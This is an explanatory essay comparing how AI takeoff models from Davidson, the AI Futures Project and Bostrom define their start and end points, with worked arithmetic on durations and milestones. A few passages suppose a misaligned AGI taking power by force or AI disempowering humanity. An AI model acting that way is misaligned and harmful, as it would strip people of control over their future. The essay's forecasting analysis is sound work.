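# How AI takeoff models define superintelligence, and whether their takeoff times can be compared

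## What a takeoff duration measures

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its length affects how much warning people get, how much safety work they can do on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and how far one company or country can pull ahead before the technology spreads. Several groups have built quantitative models to estimate it. People cite three of these models as answers to the same question, "how fast is takeoff?" They cite one for about three years and another for about one year, but the third gives no duration.

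The three-year figure comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker then known as Open Philanthropy. It is the time between AI that could take over 20% of cognitive work and AI that could take over all of it. The one-year figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which accompanies a scenario named AI 2027. It is the time between an AI that outdoes the best human coders in AI research and superintelligence. The remaining model, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much progress AI could compress into a short period and has no level of ability as its endpoint. Summaries tend to omit these details. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* kept Davidson's 20% and 100% but replaced his cognitive tasks with "human jobs", and the same blog's *My Takeaways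 From AI 2027* describes only a "one-year-or-so takeoff to superintelligence".

To measure a takeoff duration, a modeller chooses a start point, an endpoint and a quantity that grows between them, such as the share of human tasks that AI can do. The resulting duration holds only under certain conditions. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow no increase in the computing power used for training, and they suppose that their start point arrives in March 2027. Davidson lets spending on chips grow and chips improve throughout, and his range of results covers only the cases in which full automation arrives by 2100. Even if both forecasts were one year, they would imply different rates of improvement in AI software, since in Kokotajlo and Lifland's, nearly all the progress has to come from software. A further condition is whether businesses must be using the AI or whether it is enough that the AI could do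 the work.

Even authors who borrow from one another measure different intervals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, uses a takeoff period of 18 months and credits the figure to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The period runs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. It does not include the time from then to superintelligence, a later milestone that the group also tracks.

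### The basic terms

Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain handles. A plumber's cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the leak, choosing a plan and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench, which is physical work. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. A collection of narrower systems that covered every task between them would also count as AGI.

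Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is more capable than AGI, but authors differ on how much more. Davidson defines it as AI that "very significantly surpasses" humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the AI 2027 forecast, defines it more exactly, requiring the gap between ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. On a hypothetical scale where the median professional scores 100 and the best humans score 130, ASI would have to score 190.

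Many of the models track effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a training run of the same size would have ten times the effective compute. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so a factor of a thousand is three OOMs.

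The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind Davidson's summary, has a worked example with made-up inputs. Suppose AGI would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms and some weaker AI would take 10³⁰. The distance between them is 6 OOMs. Let spending on training grow at 30% a year, operations per dollar at 40% and the efficiency of algorithms at 40%. Effective compute is the product of the three, so their continuous growth rates add up, to 110% a year, which is a little under half an OOM. The time to cross the gap is then

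6 × ln(10) / 1.10 ≈ 12.6 years,

or about 13 years. The same arithmetic shows how much the choice of clock matters. Start it at an AI that needs 10³² operations, and the remaining 4 OOMs take 8.4 years. Go back to the original start point but freeze both the spending and the chips, so that only the algorithms improve, and 6 OOMs take about 35 years. The algorithms improve at the same 40% in all three cases.

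Holding compute fixed in this way separates software progress from hardware progress. A company can double its effective compute through hardware, by buying twice as many chips and training in the old way, or through software, by finding a method that needs half as many operations for the same result. The distinction is slightly blurred because software progress here means all progress that does not come from using more compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore count better training data as software, while Davidson leaves data out of his model.

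Software gets so much attention because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once to train its next AI, whereas a better chip design is no help until factories have made the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses "intelligence explosion" for the acceleration that might follow once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems, and treats the feedback loop in AI software as the classic case. A software intelligence explosion occurs when that loop accelerates progress while compute stays fixed.

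### Bostrom's clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential definition of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. Bostrom fixed this human baseline at its 2014 level so that it would not move if people became more capable. Takeoff is complete only when a machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the "civilization baseline", which is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity.

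Somewhere in between, the machine may pass what Bostrom called the crossover, after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. The company is then far from the crossover, but it might be close if its products sped up nearly everything its employees did. Recent forecasts that start at the automation of AI research begin closer to the crossover than to the level of Bostrom's ordinary adult.

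Later summaries also state Bostrom's endpoint less precisely. Davidson summarises the definition as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses nearly the same words. Bostrom's own wording encourages this shorthand. But elsewhere in the book he uses "superintelligence" on its own for minds that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains. A single system could do that while falling well short of humanity's combined ability, by a margin that would depend partly on how many copies of it could run. Using this lower threshold as the endpoint of Bostrom's takeoff therefore shortens the period being measured.

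Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three bands by what people could do while one was under way:

| Band | Length | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train new experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with existing institutions, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place |

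Bostrom thought the slow band improbable. He argued from a formula in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the skilled effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). He expected effort to rise steeply once AI neared human level, and more steeply after the crossover, while recalcitrance stayed low or fell. *Superintelligence 6* disputes this. It accepts that interest and money would flow in, but sees a large gap between that and a project that supplies most of the inputs to its own improvement. It also finds no estimate in Bostrom's chapter of how large the effort would become or where the crossover lies. Bostrom conceded that the formula stays qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. The later models try to do so, and much of the difference between their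 endpoints comes from measuring different quantities.

One year, 18 months and three years all fall in Bostrom's moderate band, but they measure different intervals. Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. He chose the earlier period deliberately, because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about the transition from sub-human but hugely consequential AI to human-level AI. For something like Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess is less than a year. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he says this transition will more likely than not happen within 12 months, but that a shortage of compute for experiments or the time needed to build chip factories could lengthen it. This estimate, rather than his three years, is therefore the one to compare with forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence.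 Authors also use the labels for takeoff speeds differently. Astral Codex Ten describes Davidson as modelling what some people had called "slow" takeoff, and reports that Davidson considers the name a mistake.

### Capability and impact

Bostrom measures takeoff by what AI can do. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes this from takeoff measured by AI's effect on the world. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. For the economy, the report defines a significant effect as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output. A transformative effect is a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate.

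A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Capabilities might jump while the economy changes slowly, if regulation, safety worries and equipment shortages keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and ease only over several decades. The reverse could happen if businesses adopted advanced systems with much less delay than earlier ones. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power by force, so output data would show no takeoff before then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a less violent version of the same worry, that capabilities could accelerate inside AI laboratories before any wide deployment and faster than outsiders could follow.

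Davidson thinks impact is probably more important than capability and harder to forecast. Forecasting impact requires everything that forecasting capability does, plus assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing work. Those assumptions can differ by domain. A lack of equipment might hold back technological progress in general and still leave whoever controls AGI with a huge military advantage. But statisticians already measure economic output, whereas nobody has a straightforward way to measure the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson admits that his capability measures are at some risk of being artefacts of a growth model. He still trusts his capability forecasts more, and his three-year figure is one of them. It requires that AI be good enough to replace the workers and that enough copies can run, but not that employers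 have made the change.

No choice of start and end points is neutral, and Davidson calls his own start point fairly arbitrary. He also suggests an interval that someone worried about loss of control might prefer, from misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power to AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned, but his model cannot calculate it directly. The published models use four kinds of end point, all of which modellers could calculate. Some models stop when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Some stop when AI is a set distance above the best humans. Others measure multiples of effective compute, or the equivalent years of ordinary progress, and specify no final level of ability. The rest stop when the economy or technology reaches a chosen rate of growth.

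## Stopping the clock when AI can do every cognitive task

Davidson's three-year figure comes from the Full Takeoff Model, his simulation of AI research and the world economy. In the summary Open Philanthropy published in 2023, he considers three ways to define the start and end of takeoff. The first is economic growth, such as the time it takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year, but this measures AI's impact rather than its capabilities. The second is the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. He chose the third, the share that AI could automate by taking over the work of everyone who now does it, because this better reflects what all the world's AI systems could do together. At 100%, AI could replace all human cognitive output. Davidson thinks that by then, AI able to permanently disempower humanity would very likely exist.

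He starts the clock at 20% because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could bring AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so by a rough estimate, AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

The percentages depend on how much each task counts. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights a task by the total pay people earned for it in 2020, so a task that accounted for $500 billion of $50 trillion in pay would count as 1%. Fixing the weights keeps the measure from understating how much AI has taken over. Once AI does a task cheaply, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it, so a weight based on current pay would fall. The drawback, which Davidson accepts, is that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, and AI will help create new ones.

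### Good enough, and enough copies

AI can "readily automate" a task only if it is good enough to do the work readily and there is enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires. Employers don't need to have switched to AI yet. If an AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, AI could not yet readily automate half the tasks, because one copy cannot replace half the workforce. Similarly, if people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful emails a day.

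Davidson's definition of AGI requires only that AI be able to do every cognitive task, so one copy is enough. He finds that requiring only one copy usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year, because training an AI takes so much more computing power than running it. With 2020 algorithms, his best guesses are 10³⁶ operations to train an AGI and 10¹⁶ operations a second to run one. A cluster that completed the training in four months would perform about 10²⁹ operations a second, enough to run 10 trillion copies.

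So much spare computing power could even bring full automation before AGI. AI systems often do better when they have longer to think. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer might therefore train an AI with a tenth of the compute that AGI needs, then give it 100 times as long to think. Davidson thinks trading training compute for thinking time in this way could lower the training requirement for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. But his estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence starts from an AGI that does not depend on this trade. His three years can therefore end before his "less than a year" begins, and adding the two would leave out any time between them.

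### How the model arrives at three years

The calculation begins with how much compute it would take to train AGI. Davidson adapts the estimates in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which used the human brain as its main point of comparison. His median is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. This means, roughly, that experts given that much computing power in 2020, and two to five years to experiment with it, could have trained AGI.

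Next comes the distance from AI that can perform 20% of tasks to AGI, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is 4 OOMs, so AI would reach 20% at 10³² operations and 100% at 10³⁶. For points in between he interpolates. The evidence for the size of the gap is weak and points in different directions:

- OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train its language model GPT-3 as it had used for GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs.
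- In people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points, which suggests a gap of only 1 or 2 OOMs. But this treats intelligence as a single scale and ignores the likelihood that AI will be much better at some tasks than others.
- Businesses find it hard to hand over part of a job. An AI that could take over a fifth of the work without a long reorganisation might have to be almost as capable as one that could take over everything, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.
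- Some work may require training on tasks that last months instead of seconds. If AI can reach 20% without such training but cannot reach 100%, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

The time to cross the gap depends on how fast algorithms, chips and spending together raise the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson expects spending to jump once AI can automate a few percent of tasks and investors "wake up" to its value. Part of the increase comes from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, which can happen quickly but only up to a limit.

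For a simple version of the sum, suppose that the larger share of chips covers 1 OOM of the 4. Everything else grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year and has to cover the other 3, so takeoff lasts

3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years,

which Davidson rounds to 8. If the gap were 6 OOMs, the same sum would give 12.5 years, and if it were 2 OOMs, 2.5 years. Halving the gap from 4 OOMs cuts the time to a third, because the one-off gain from using more of the world's chips then covers half the distance. Faster growth also helps. At 0.8 OOMs a year, the original gap would take 3.75 years.

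The description so far assumes that people do all the research. In the full model, AI takes over more of the research on algorithms and chips as effective compute grows. If AI did half the research tasks, people could put twice as much effort into the rest, and the amount of research done each year would initially at least double. More research increases effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation also raises world output, which makes more money available for chips. The model uses a production function to limit these gains, because research still needs equipment, computing power for experiments and the tasks AI cannot yet do.

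In Davidson's simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and he reproduces this number with simple arithmetic. Let x be the remaining fraction of the journey to full automation. Without help from AI, progress has a constant speed of 1, and the last 80% takes 0.8 units of time. If AI speeds up progress in proportion to the work it has taken over, the speed is 1/x, and the same stretch takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units. Dividing 0.8 by 0.32 gives 2.5.

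The three-year figure emerges in stages:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, with people doing all the research | 8 years |
| Full model, with people doing all the research | 12 years |
| Full model, with AI taking over research | 5 years |
| Median of many runs, with a narrower typical gap | 4 years |
| Same, but AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

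For the last two rows, Davidson and his collaborators ran the model 10,000 times, drawing its inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible. They rejected combinations in which existing AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This ruled out pairing an easily trained AGI with a very wide gap, which would put the 20% mark within reach of existing systems, and brought the median gap down to 3.3 OOMs. The duration falls by a final year because, if AI research is easier to automate than other work, AI is already doing much more than 20% of it when the economy-wide clock starts. Davidson's headline duration therefore includes a head start for AI research, and it is longer when he times the same model on research tasks alone.

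### How wide the range is

Davidson used his judgement to adjust the model's results. He put about 10 percentage points more probability on takeoffs of under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model cannot represent. Otherwise he expected takeoff to last about 30% longer, since collecting data, putting AI to work in research and moving people to new tasks all take time. He made no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow down for safety. The table gives the years between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy and being able to do 100%. The last column uses a median training requirement for AGI of about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶.

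| Percentile | Model | Davidson's own view | Model, lower training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 6.1 |

Davidson himself gives about a 25% chance of a takeoff under one year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten, if AGI arrives by 2100. For someone who accepts the lower training requirement, he gives about 40%, 70% and 90%. Even for a single set of beliefs, the median takeoff time is only precise enough to give as "about three years". Davidson's summary reports a median takeoff of 2.9 years and a median AGI date of 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical account of the same model, reports 3.6 years and 2045.

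The training requirement matters so much because it limits the gap from 20% to 100% automation. If AGI is only a few orders of magnitude beyond existing systems, that gap must be even smaller. An AGI that is easier to train also arrives while companies are using only a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs, so they can cross much of the gap just by using more chips. In the model, the lower requirement moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to about 2034.

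The AI Futures Project reports that the model's date for AGI moves from 2040 with Davidson's original settings to the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. Epoch AI, the research organisation that programmed the model, later estimated that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. Without any help from automation, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take about ten years at 2.5-fold growth and a little under four at twelvefold, if companies could keep up the pace.

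The AI Futures Project's update concerns the date of AGI, though, and an earlier date does not by itself imply a shorter takeoff. For a fixed training requirement, a wider gap means that AI starts helping with research earlier, so AGI comes sooner but takeoff lasts longer. In Davidson's experiments with the model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years. The three-year takeoff estimate comes from 2023 inputs, so it would be a mistake to combine it unchanged with an AGI date based on newer ones.

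### The last few percent

If the clock stops only when AI can do 100% of cognitive tasks, a few difficult tasks can keep it running for a long time. Davidson points out that most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and that society may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI might likewise take over 20% of today's work by using its speed, memory and huge supplies of data, then struggle with tasks where those advantages matter less. Computers also took decades to progress from human amateur to champion level at chess, Go and draughts. Davidson replies that the relevant range of skill may be narrower, since people who are paid to play differ less in skill than players in general, and that those programs had no AI helping to improve them.

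He once gave more weight to the possibility that the final 10% of tasks would cause a long delay. He now thinks that AI able to do 90% of cognitive work would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the remainder would not take long. His arithmetic for the effect of automation supports this if tasks are spread evenly along the route. Going from 80% to 100% then takes 0.2²/2 = 0.02 units of time, one sixteenth of the 0.32 units for the whole takeoff, or a little over two months of a three-year takeoff. The objection, however, is that the last tasks may lie much further away than an even spread implies. His argument is also weaker if the last tasks are part of AI research itself, or if AI can learn them only from data that take years to collect, since the model leaves data out.

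Davidson's definition of the endpoint does not count some apparent obstacles. One reader suggested that the last human task in AI research would be checking work that people did not yet trust AI to do alone. Davidson answered that if lack of trust were the only obstacle, AI could still count as able to automate 100%. People might therefore keep doing some of the work well after the endpoint.

Davidson expects that AI could disempower humanity only after it can do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, but probably before it can do 100%. If so, slow progress on the last few percent would lengthen the measured takeoff without giving people any more time to prepare for that danger.

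### From professional to superintelligent

An AI that reaches Davidson's endpoint matches human professionals. It may be far better than they are at many tasks, since its weakest abilities determine when it reaches 100%. But the definition does not require this, or that AI as a whole exceed humanity by any particular margin. The *Takeoff speeds report* has a separate milestone for AI as a whole, the year in which there is enough computing power to run 10 billion AGIs. Davidson takes this as a sign that AI's collective abilities significantly exceed humanity's. The model can calculate that year because it depends only on when someone trains an AGI and how many copies the available chips can run.

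Davidson's definition of superintelligence requires AI to surpass humans "very significantly", but he gives no unit or threshold for that, and the Full Takeoff Model has no corresponding level of effective compute. His estimate that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AGI is therefore based on an argument about how fast AI would be improving and his judgement that this is fast enough. Astral Codex Ten quotes an earlier wording of the estimate, which put the time at 1 to 12 months.

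The argument starts with human researchers already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. AGI would multiply the research workforce by more than ten. In a rough calculation that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He multiplies this by 100, to 4 million researcher-years, because the easier discoveries will have been made by the time AGI arrives. If AGI took 10³² operations to train, a tenth of the computing power from the training run could then run 100 million AGIs. They would complete 4 million researcher-years of work in 0.04 years, so the next doubling would take about two weeks, though Davidson calls it about a month.

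If software efficiency kept doubling every month for a year, it would rise 4,096-fold, or 3.6 OOMs. That is nearly as large as Davidson's best guess for the whole gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%. Davidson thinks progress could be faster still, and puts the chance of a temporary "software-only singularity", in which AGIs improve software at an accelerating rate on roughly fixed hardware, at about 65%. Chips might also be improving quickly by then, since AI would have been helping to design and manufacture them for years.

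Other things besides a shortage of compute for experiments could slow this down. Software might by then be much harder to improve, or researchers might have to wait for training runs that last months. If AGI took fewer than 10²⁸ operations to train, there might not be enough computing power to run a large workforce of AGIs. Davidson still keeps to his estimate, provided people don't deliberately slow down.

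Davidson's estimate deserves less weight than his figure of three years, because he concentrated on the approach to AGI and, as the AI Futures Project notes, does not claim that his model describes progress after full automation well. He also does not say how far above human professionals a superintelligence has to be, so even readers who accept the reasoning about software doublings could disagree on whether 3.6 OOMs would be enough.

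## Stopping the clock at a set distance above the best humans

Davidson does not specify how far beyond human level a superintelligence has to be. The AI Futures Project requires AI's lead over the best humans to be twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The main argument for this kind of endpoint is that, like Davidson's, it measures what AI can do regardless of how quickly anyone adopts it. The project defines the endpoint by what a system could do if it were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The project also considered extrapolating AI revenue until it made up most of the world economy. It gives that method some weight but prefers to forecast capabilities, because revenue trends change all the time and it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

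An endpoint set a fixed distance above humans also suits a model of self-improving AI. The speed of AI research depends partly on how good the researchers are, so "as good as the best human researcher" is both a level of ability and an input to the next stage of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on AI research for this reason and expect other abilities to follow with varying delays. The drawback is that nobody has observed a mind at the endpoint, so forecasters have to extend a scale built from differences between people well past the most able person.

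### Two sets of milestones

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, the interviewer asked why AI 2027 expected superhuman AI so soon. Lifland first checked which kind of superhuman AI he meant, because the answer depends on the milestone. The AI Futures Project published one set of milestones in April 2025 and another in December 2025. Several milestones kept their names, but the conditions for reaching them changed.

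| Stage | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | Superhuman coder (SC): does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, on 5% of its compute | Automated coder (AC): working alone, is as productive as all the project's human coders would be without AI, on 5% of its compute |
| AI automates AI research | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): matches the best human researcher, with the same speed and number of agents | SAR: gives the project as much research taste as if all its human researchers matched the best one, on 1% of its compute, and also qualifies as an AC |
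| AI far exceeds the best researchers | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): twice the gap, in doublings of the value of labour, with the same speed and number of agents | SIAR: twice the gap, in standard deviations, within the SAR's compute limits |
| AI matches top experts in general | No milestone | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | ASI: twice the gap at every cognitive task, compared with the whole profession | ASI: could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, at twice the gap |

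In the April definitions, "30 times as fast" refers to how quickly an agent finishes a task, not how fast it thinks. If the company also had 30 times as many agents as human researchers, it would have 900 times as much working time as those researchers supply. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a leading company would have enough chips for this. They projected that in 2027 it would own the equivalent of 10 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. On 5% of them, it could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, which they considered equal to 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans.

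The December definitions drop both factors of 30. An AC only has to replace the human coders, so it is easier to reach than an SC and should arrive earlier. For the same course of events, takeoff would therefore be longer when measured from AC than from SC. The SAR also became easier to reach. Its definition now concerns "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Research taste gets a smaller share of compute than coding does because AI companies currently spend less human labour on choosing experiments than on writing code.

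TED-AI, the new milestone, resembles Davidson's endpoint but compares AI with top experts instead of ordinary professionals. Its rule about copies falls between Davidson's rules for AGI and for full automation. A TED-AI must be able to do any 10% of the remote jobs in question at once, using no more than half of the AI computing power in the US.

The 95% threshold in the December definition of ASI also affects the endpoint, because it allows AI to fall short in one remote job out of twenty. Under the April definition, a single cognitive task at which AI lagged could delay the endpoint, a problem Davidson also has with his last few percent.

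### What "twice the gap" means

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and a company's top human researcher by the value of their labour, but their two descriptions of the gap don't quite match. Suppose the top researcher is worth 8 median researchers, a lead of three doublings. In one description, the SIAR's lead over the top researcher is "2 doublings more" than that, or five doublings, so the SIAR is worth 32 top researchers. In the other, the lead is "2x greater in log space", or six doublings, so the SIAR is worth 64. The two descriptions agree only if the top researcher is worth exactly 4 median researchers.

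Their own calculation uses the six-doubling version. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. A SIAR is two of these median-to-best steps above the top researcher, so they squared 3.25 to get about 10.6 and rounded it to 10. Adding two doublings instead would have given 13, so at this ratio the choice makes little difference.

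They counted in doublings because they assumed that the value of researchers' labour follows a lognormal distribution, in which equal steps up the scale multiply the value by equal amounts. Measuring the gap by subtraction would set a much lower threshold. If the median researcher is worth 1 and the top researcher is worth 8, the gap is 7. An AI twice that gap, or 14, above the top researcher would be worth 22, less than three top researchers.

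The December model replaces doublings of labour value with standard deviations (SDs). The AI Futures Project imagines drawing unlimited numbers of people from the process that produced the relevant population, as if from parallel Earths. It finds the fraction of those people whom the AI would outperform, then converts that fraction into SDs above the median with the normal curve. An AI that outperforms 97.7% of them is 2 SD up. If s stands for a position on this scale, AI becomes a SIAR when

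s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)].

Since the median human is at zero, the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the top human is, measured in standard deviations.

The bar therefore depends on how many people the top human is the best of. If the best person in a group of a given size sits at the matching percentile, so that the best of 100 is at the 99th, the formula gives:

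| Size of population | Best person | AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 SD | 7 SD |
| 1,000 | 3.1 SD | 9 SD |
| 2 million | 4.9 SD | 15 SD |

If an AI company expanded from 100 researchers to 1,000 of similar quality, the bar for a SIAR would rise by more than 2 SD without any change in the AI. The definition also needs parallel Earths, because only one person in nearly 700 billion would reach even the lowest bar in the table, 7 SD above the median, and that many people is about 80 times the Earth's population. At 15 SD, the figure is roughly one person in 10⁴⁸.

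For ASI, which has to surpass people at nearly everything, the same problem would arise separately for each job. Some professions have a few hundred members and others have millions, and some select much more strictly than others, so the AI Futures Project uses one population for every task. It defines the median professional as the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained professionally for the job. About 2 million students take the test each year, so if one year's students also supply the best human, the bar is near 15 SD. As worded, the definition changes only the median, but the reason given for it, that professions differ in size and competence, applies equally to the best human. The population could also be larger than one year's students, which would raise the bar further.

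The SIAR's scale describes researchers whom a leading AI company has already selected for ability, while most people who take the SAT would never have been hired for those jobs. One SD can therefore mean a different amount of skill in each population, so an ASI at 15 SD is not necessarily about twice as far up as a SIAR at 7.

If the lognormal assumption is right, changing from doublings to SDs doesn't change what counts as a SIAR, because a fixed number of doublings equals a fixed number of SDs. If a top researcher has 3.7 times the median's research taste, a SIAR has 3.7³, or about 51, times the median's and 14 times the top researcher's. If the assumption fails, the two definitions differ. Rank measures only how many people an AI outperforms, and nobody can check how much more a researcher at 9 SD would achieve than one at 3. The model also needs a separate estimate of how many SDs an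 AI gains from each OOM of effective compute.

### How the 2025 forecast arrives at one year

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed workforce, fixed compute and no help from AI. They then estimated how many times faster AI at each milestone would make software progress, and let that multiplier rise exponentially as AI moved from one milestone to the next. The ranges cover the middle 80% of their distributions.

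| Step | Human-only years | Speed-up from AI | Calendar years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 |

A short formula comes close to the results of their simulation. If people alone would need H years, and the speed-up rises exponentially from a to b, the calendar time is

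H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the step from SAR to SIAR, this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10), or 0.30 years, so AI does 19 years of human research in less than four months. In the last step, it does 95 years of human research in about two months.

The estimate of four years from SC to SAR comes from asking what the SC might lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 15% chance that it would lack nothing, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They gave 25% to the company needing new training tasks that use no more compute than the old ones, and 30% to it needing new tasks that use much more. The remaining 30% went to a scientific obstacle. For example, an AI's slow way of learning from data might be good enough for coding but not for research. They guessed that people would take years, but not decades, to overcome such an obstacle.

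The 19 years depend directly on the definition of the endpoint. Suppose people had done 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matched the company's median researcher, and needed 5 more to match its best. Total research would then have grown by a factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of total research raises the value of the AI's labour by a fixed number of doublings. The gap from the best researcher to the endpoint is twice as large, so total research must grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 years' worth to 33.75, an increase of about 19. If the earlier gap had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60.

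The exact definition of superintelligence matters much more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. If a SIAR had to be three times the gap above the best researcher instead of twice, people would need 36 years instead of 19. But the calendar time would grow by only about five weeks, because the AI would also be speeding up research more by the end. If software is harder to improve, and the earlier gap took 25 years (the top of their 80% range), a SIAR at twice the gap would take about 6 calendar years and one at three times the gap about 16.

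For the final step, the authors estimated that reaching the same distance above the whole profession would take a bit less than another SAR-to-SIAR jump, and that extending this ability to every cognitive task would take about half a jump more. They rounded the total up to 1.5 jumps. The extra half is based on a guess that an AI extremely good at AI research would easily learn most other skills, and little else in the forecast connects research ability with general ability.

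The speed-ups are also largely based on judgement. An SC might make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways that faster coding could save computing power, such as smaller experiments and fewer runs ruined by bugs. They estimated a combined speed-up of 5.8 times, then reduced it to 5. A similar list for the SAR gave 417 times, which they thought was too high, so they relied instead on two estimates based on small surveys, which gave 26 and 24 times.

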